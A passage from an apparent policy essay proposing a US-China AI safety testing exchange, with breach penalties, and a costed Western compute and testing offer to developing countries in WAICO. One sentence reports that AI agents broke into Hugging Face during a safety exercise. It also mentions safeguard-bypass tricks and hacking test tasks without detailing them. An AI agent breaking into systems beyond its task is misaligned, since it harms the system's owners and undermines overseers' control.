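Each side would withhold much information. The United States would withhold its models' parameters, undisclosed software flaws and the tricks that testers use to get around safeguards. China would withhold its political test questions, personal data and any work for the army. Neither should share biology questions whose answers could help someone build a weapon. The host would run repeat tests on its own machines, and the visitors would leave with only the scores. Test tasks also need protection, because a developer could use them to train a model to hack better. Testers would have to replace the tasks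 regularly and keep them away from developers.

The response to a breach should depend on its seriousness. If a report is late, the other government asks why and can delay its own next report. If the scores conflict, both teams repeat the test within 30 days. If falsification is proven, the exchange returns to its opening stage for a year, and the offending government has to explain what action it took against the company responsible. A second falsification ends the exchange but leaves the incident channel open.

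Supporters of linkage would want to cancel chip licences too. That might deter cheating more, but it would also give Beijing a strong reason never to admit a company's mistake. Beijing has less to lose by admitting one if the penalty stays within the exchange.

The exchange would have gaps even if both sides behaved well. It would not cover military models or models that companies use internally before release. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so a report filed just before release would have come too late. The tests could also miss dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

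Chris McGuire thinks the relationship may not support much more than the September agreement, and his doubt applies most to the repeat tests. China might stop after the opening stage, and so might the United States, whose testing centre has little money. British observers could help with the repeat tests if Beijing accepted them as neutral. Even the opening stage alone would help both governments interpret each other's safety claims.

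### What to offer developing countries

Many governments that joined WAICO want computing power, trained staff and some influence over the rules. A Western alternative has to provide these whether or not a country also works with China. Britain has made a start with its plan, reported by Al Bayan, to share its institute's expertise with countries that want to test models independently of developers.

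A fuller offer would include shared computing centres, local teams that can test models, data in local languages, and training for officials. It should let governments run any model, including Chinese ones, and move their data if they change supplier. The following budget covers 20 countries for five years, and its prices are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
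| Chips and servers | Five regional centres with 1,000 chips each, at $50,000 per chip | $250 million |
| Buildings and power equipment | 7.5 megawatts at $12 million each | $90 million |
| Electricity, repairs and staff | $32 million a year | $160 million |
| Testing teams | 20 teams at $2 million a year | $200 million |
| Training | 500 officials a year at $20,000 each | $50 million |
| Language data | 40 languages at $1 million each | $40 million |
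| Total | | $790 million |

That is $158 million a year, or roughly twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Several rich countries could share the bill without much difficulty. But 5,000 chips is half the number of H200s that some Chinese internet companies had each obtained by November. The centres could adapt and run open-weight models for hospitals, schools and farms, but they could not train one that competes with the leading models. Western governments should state this limit plainly, because developing countries have heard large promises about technology before.

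The American chip rule complicates the offer because it covers exports to WAICO members such as Brazil and Indonesia. The rule exempts American-headquartered companies that meet its reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An American cloud company could therefore find it easier than a Brazilian university to put chips in São Paulo. Washington could give the shared centres the same exemption if they reported who used them. Those reports would also help Washington detect diversion to China.

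American conduct gives developing countries other reasons for doubt. Earlier in 2026 Washington stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners, and even Britain lost access to some models for a time. A health ministry in Kenya would reasonably ask how long its access would last. The United States also wants other countries to buy American products but opposes international rules that would give those countries a say. China offers them seats in WAICO, even if those seats carry little power.

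Britain, France and Germany ask China to accept independent checks on AI, but they resisted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons that most developing countries wanted. These positions may be consistent, since civilian testing and arms control are different issues, but diplomats from developing countries may still think the three governments prefer rules that apply to others.

Western governments should not demand that countries leave WAICO in return for help. Brazil is a member and has an AI bill modelled on European law, and the West could lose that influence by forcing a choice. Western governments would do better to help members negotiate inside the organisation, starting with clauses that let a buyer change suppliers. Chinese scholars also recommend such clauses, so Beijing would find it awkward to call them a Western plot.
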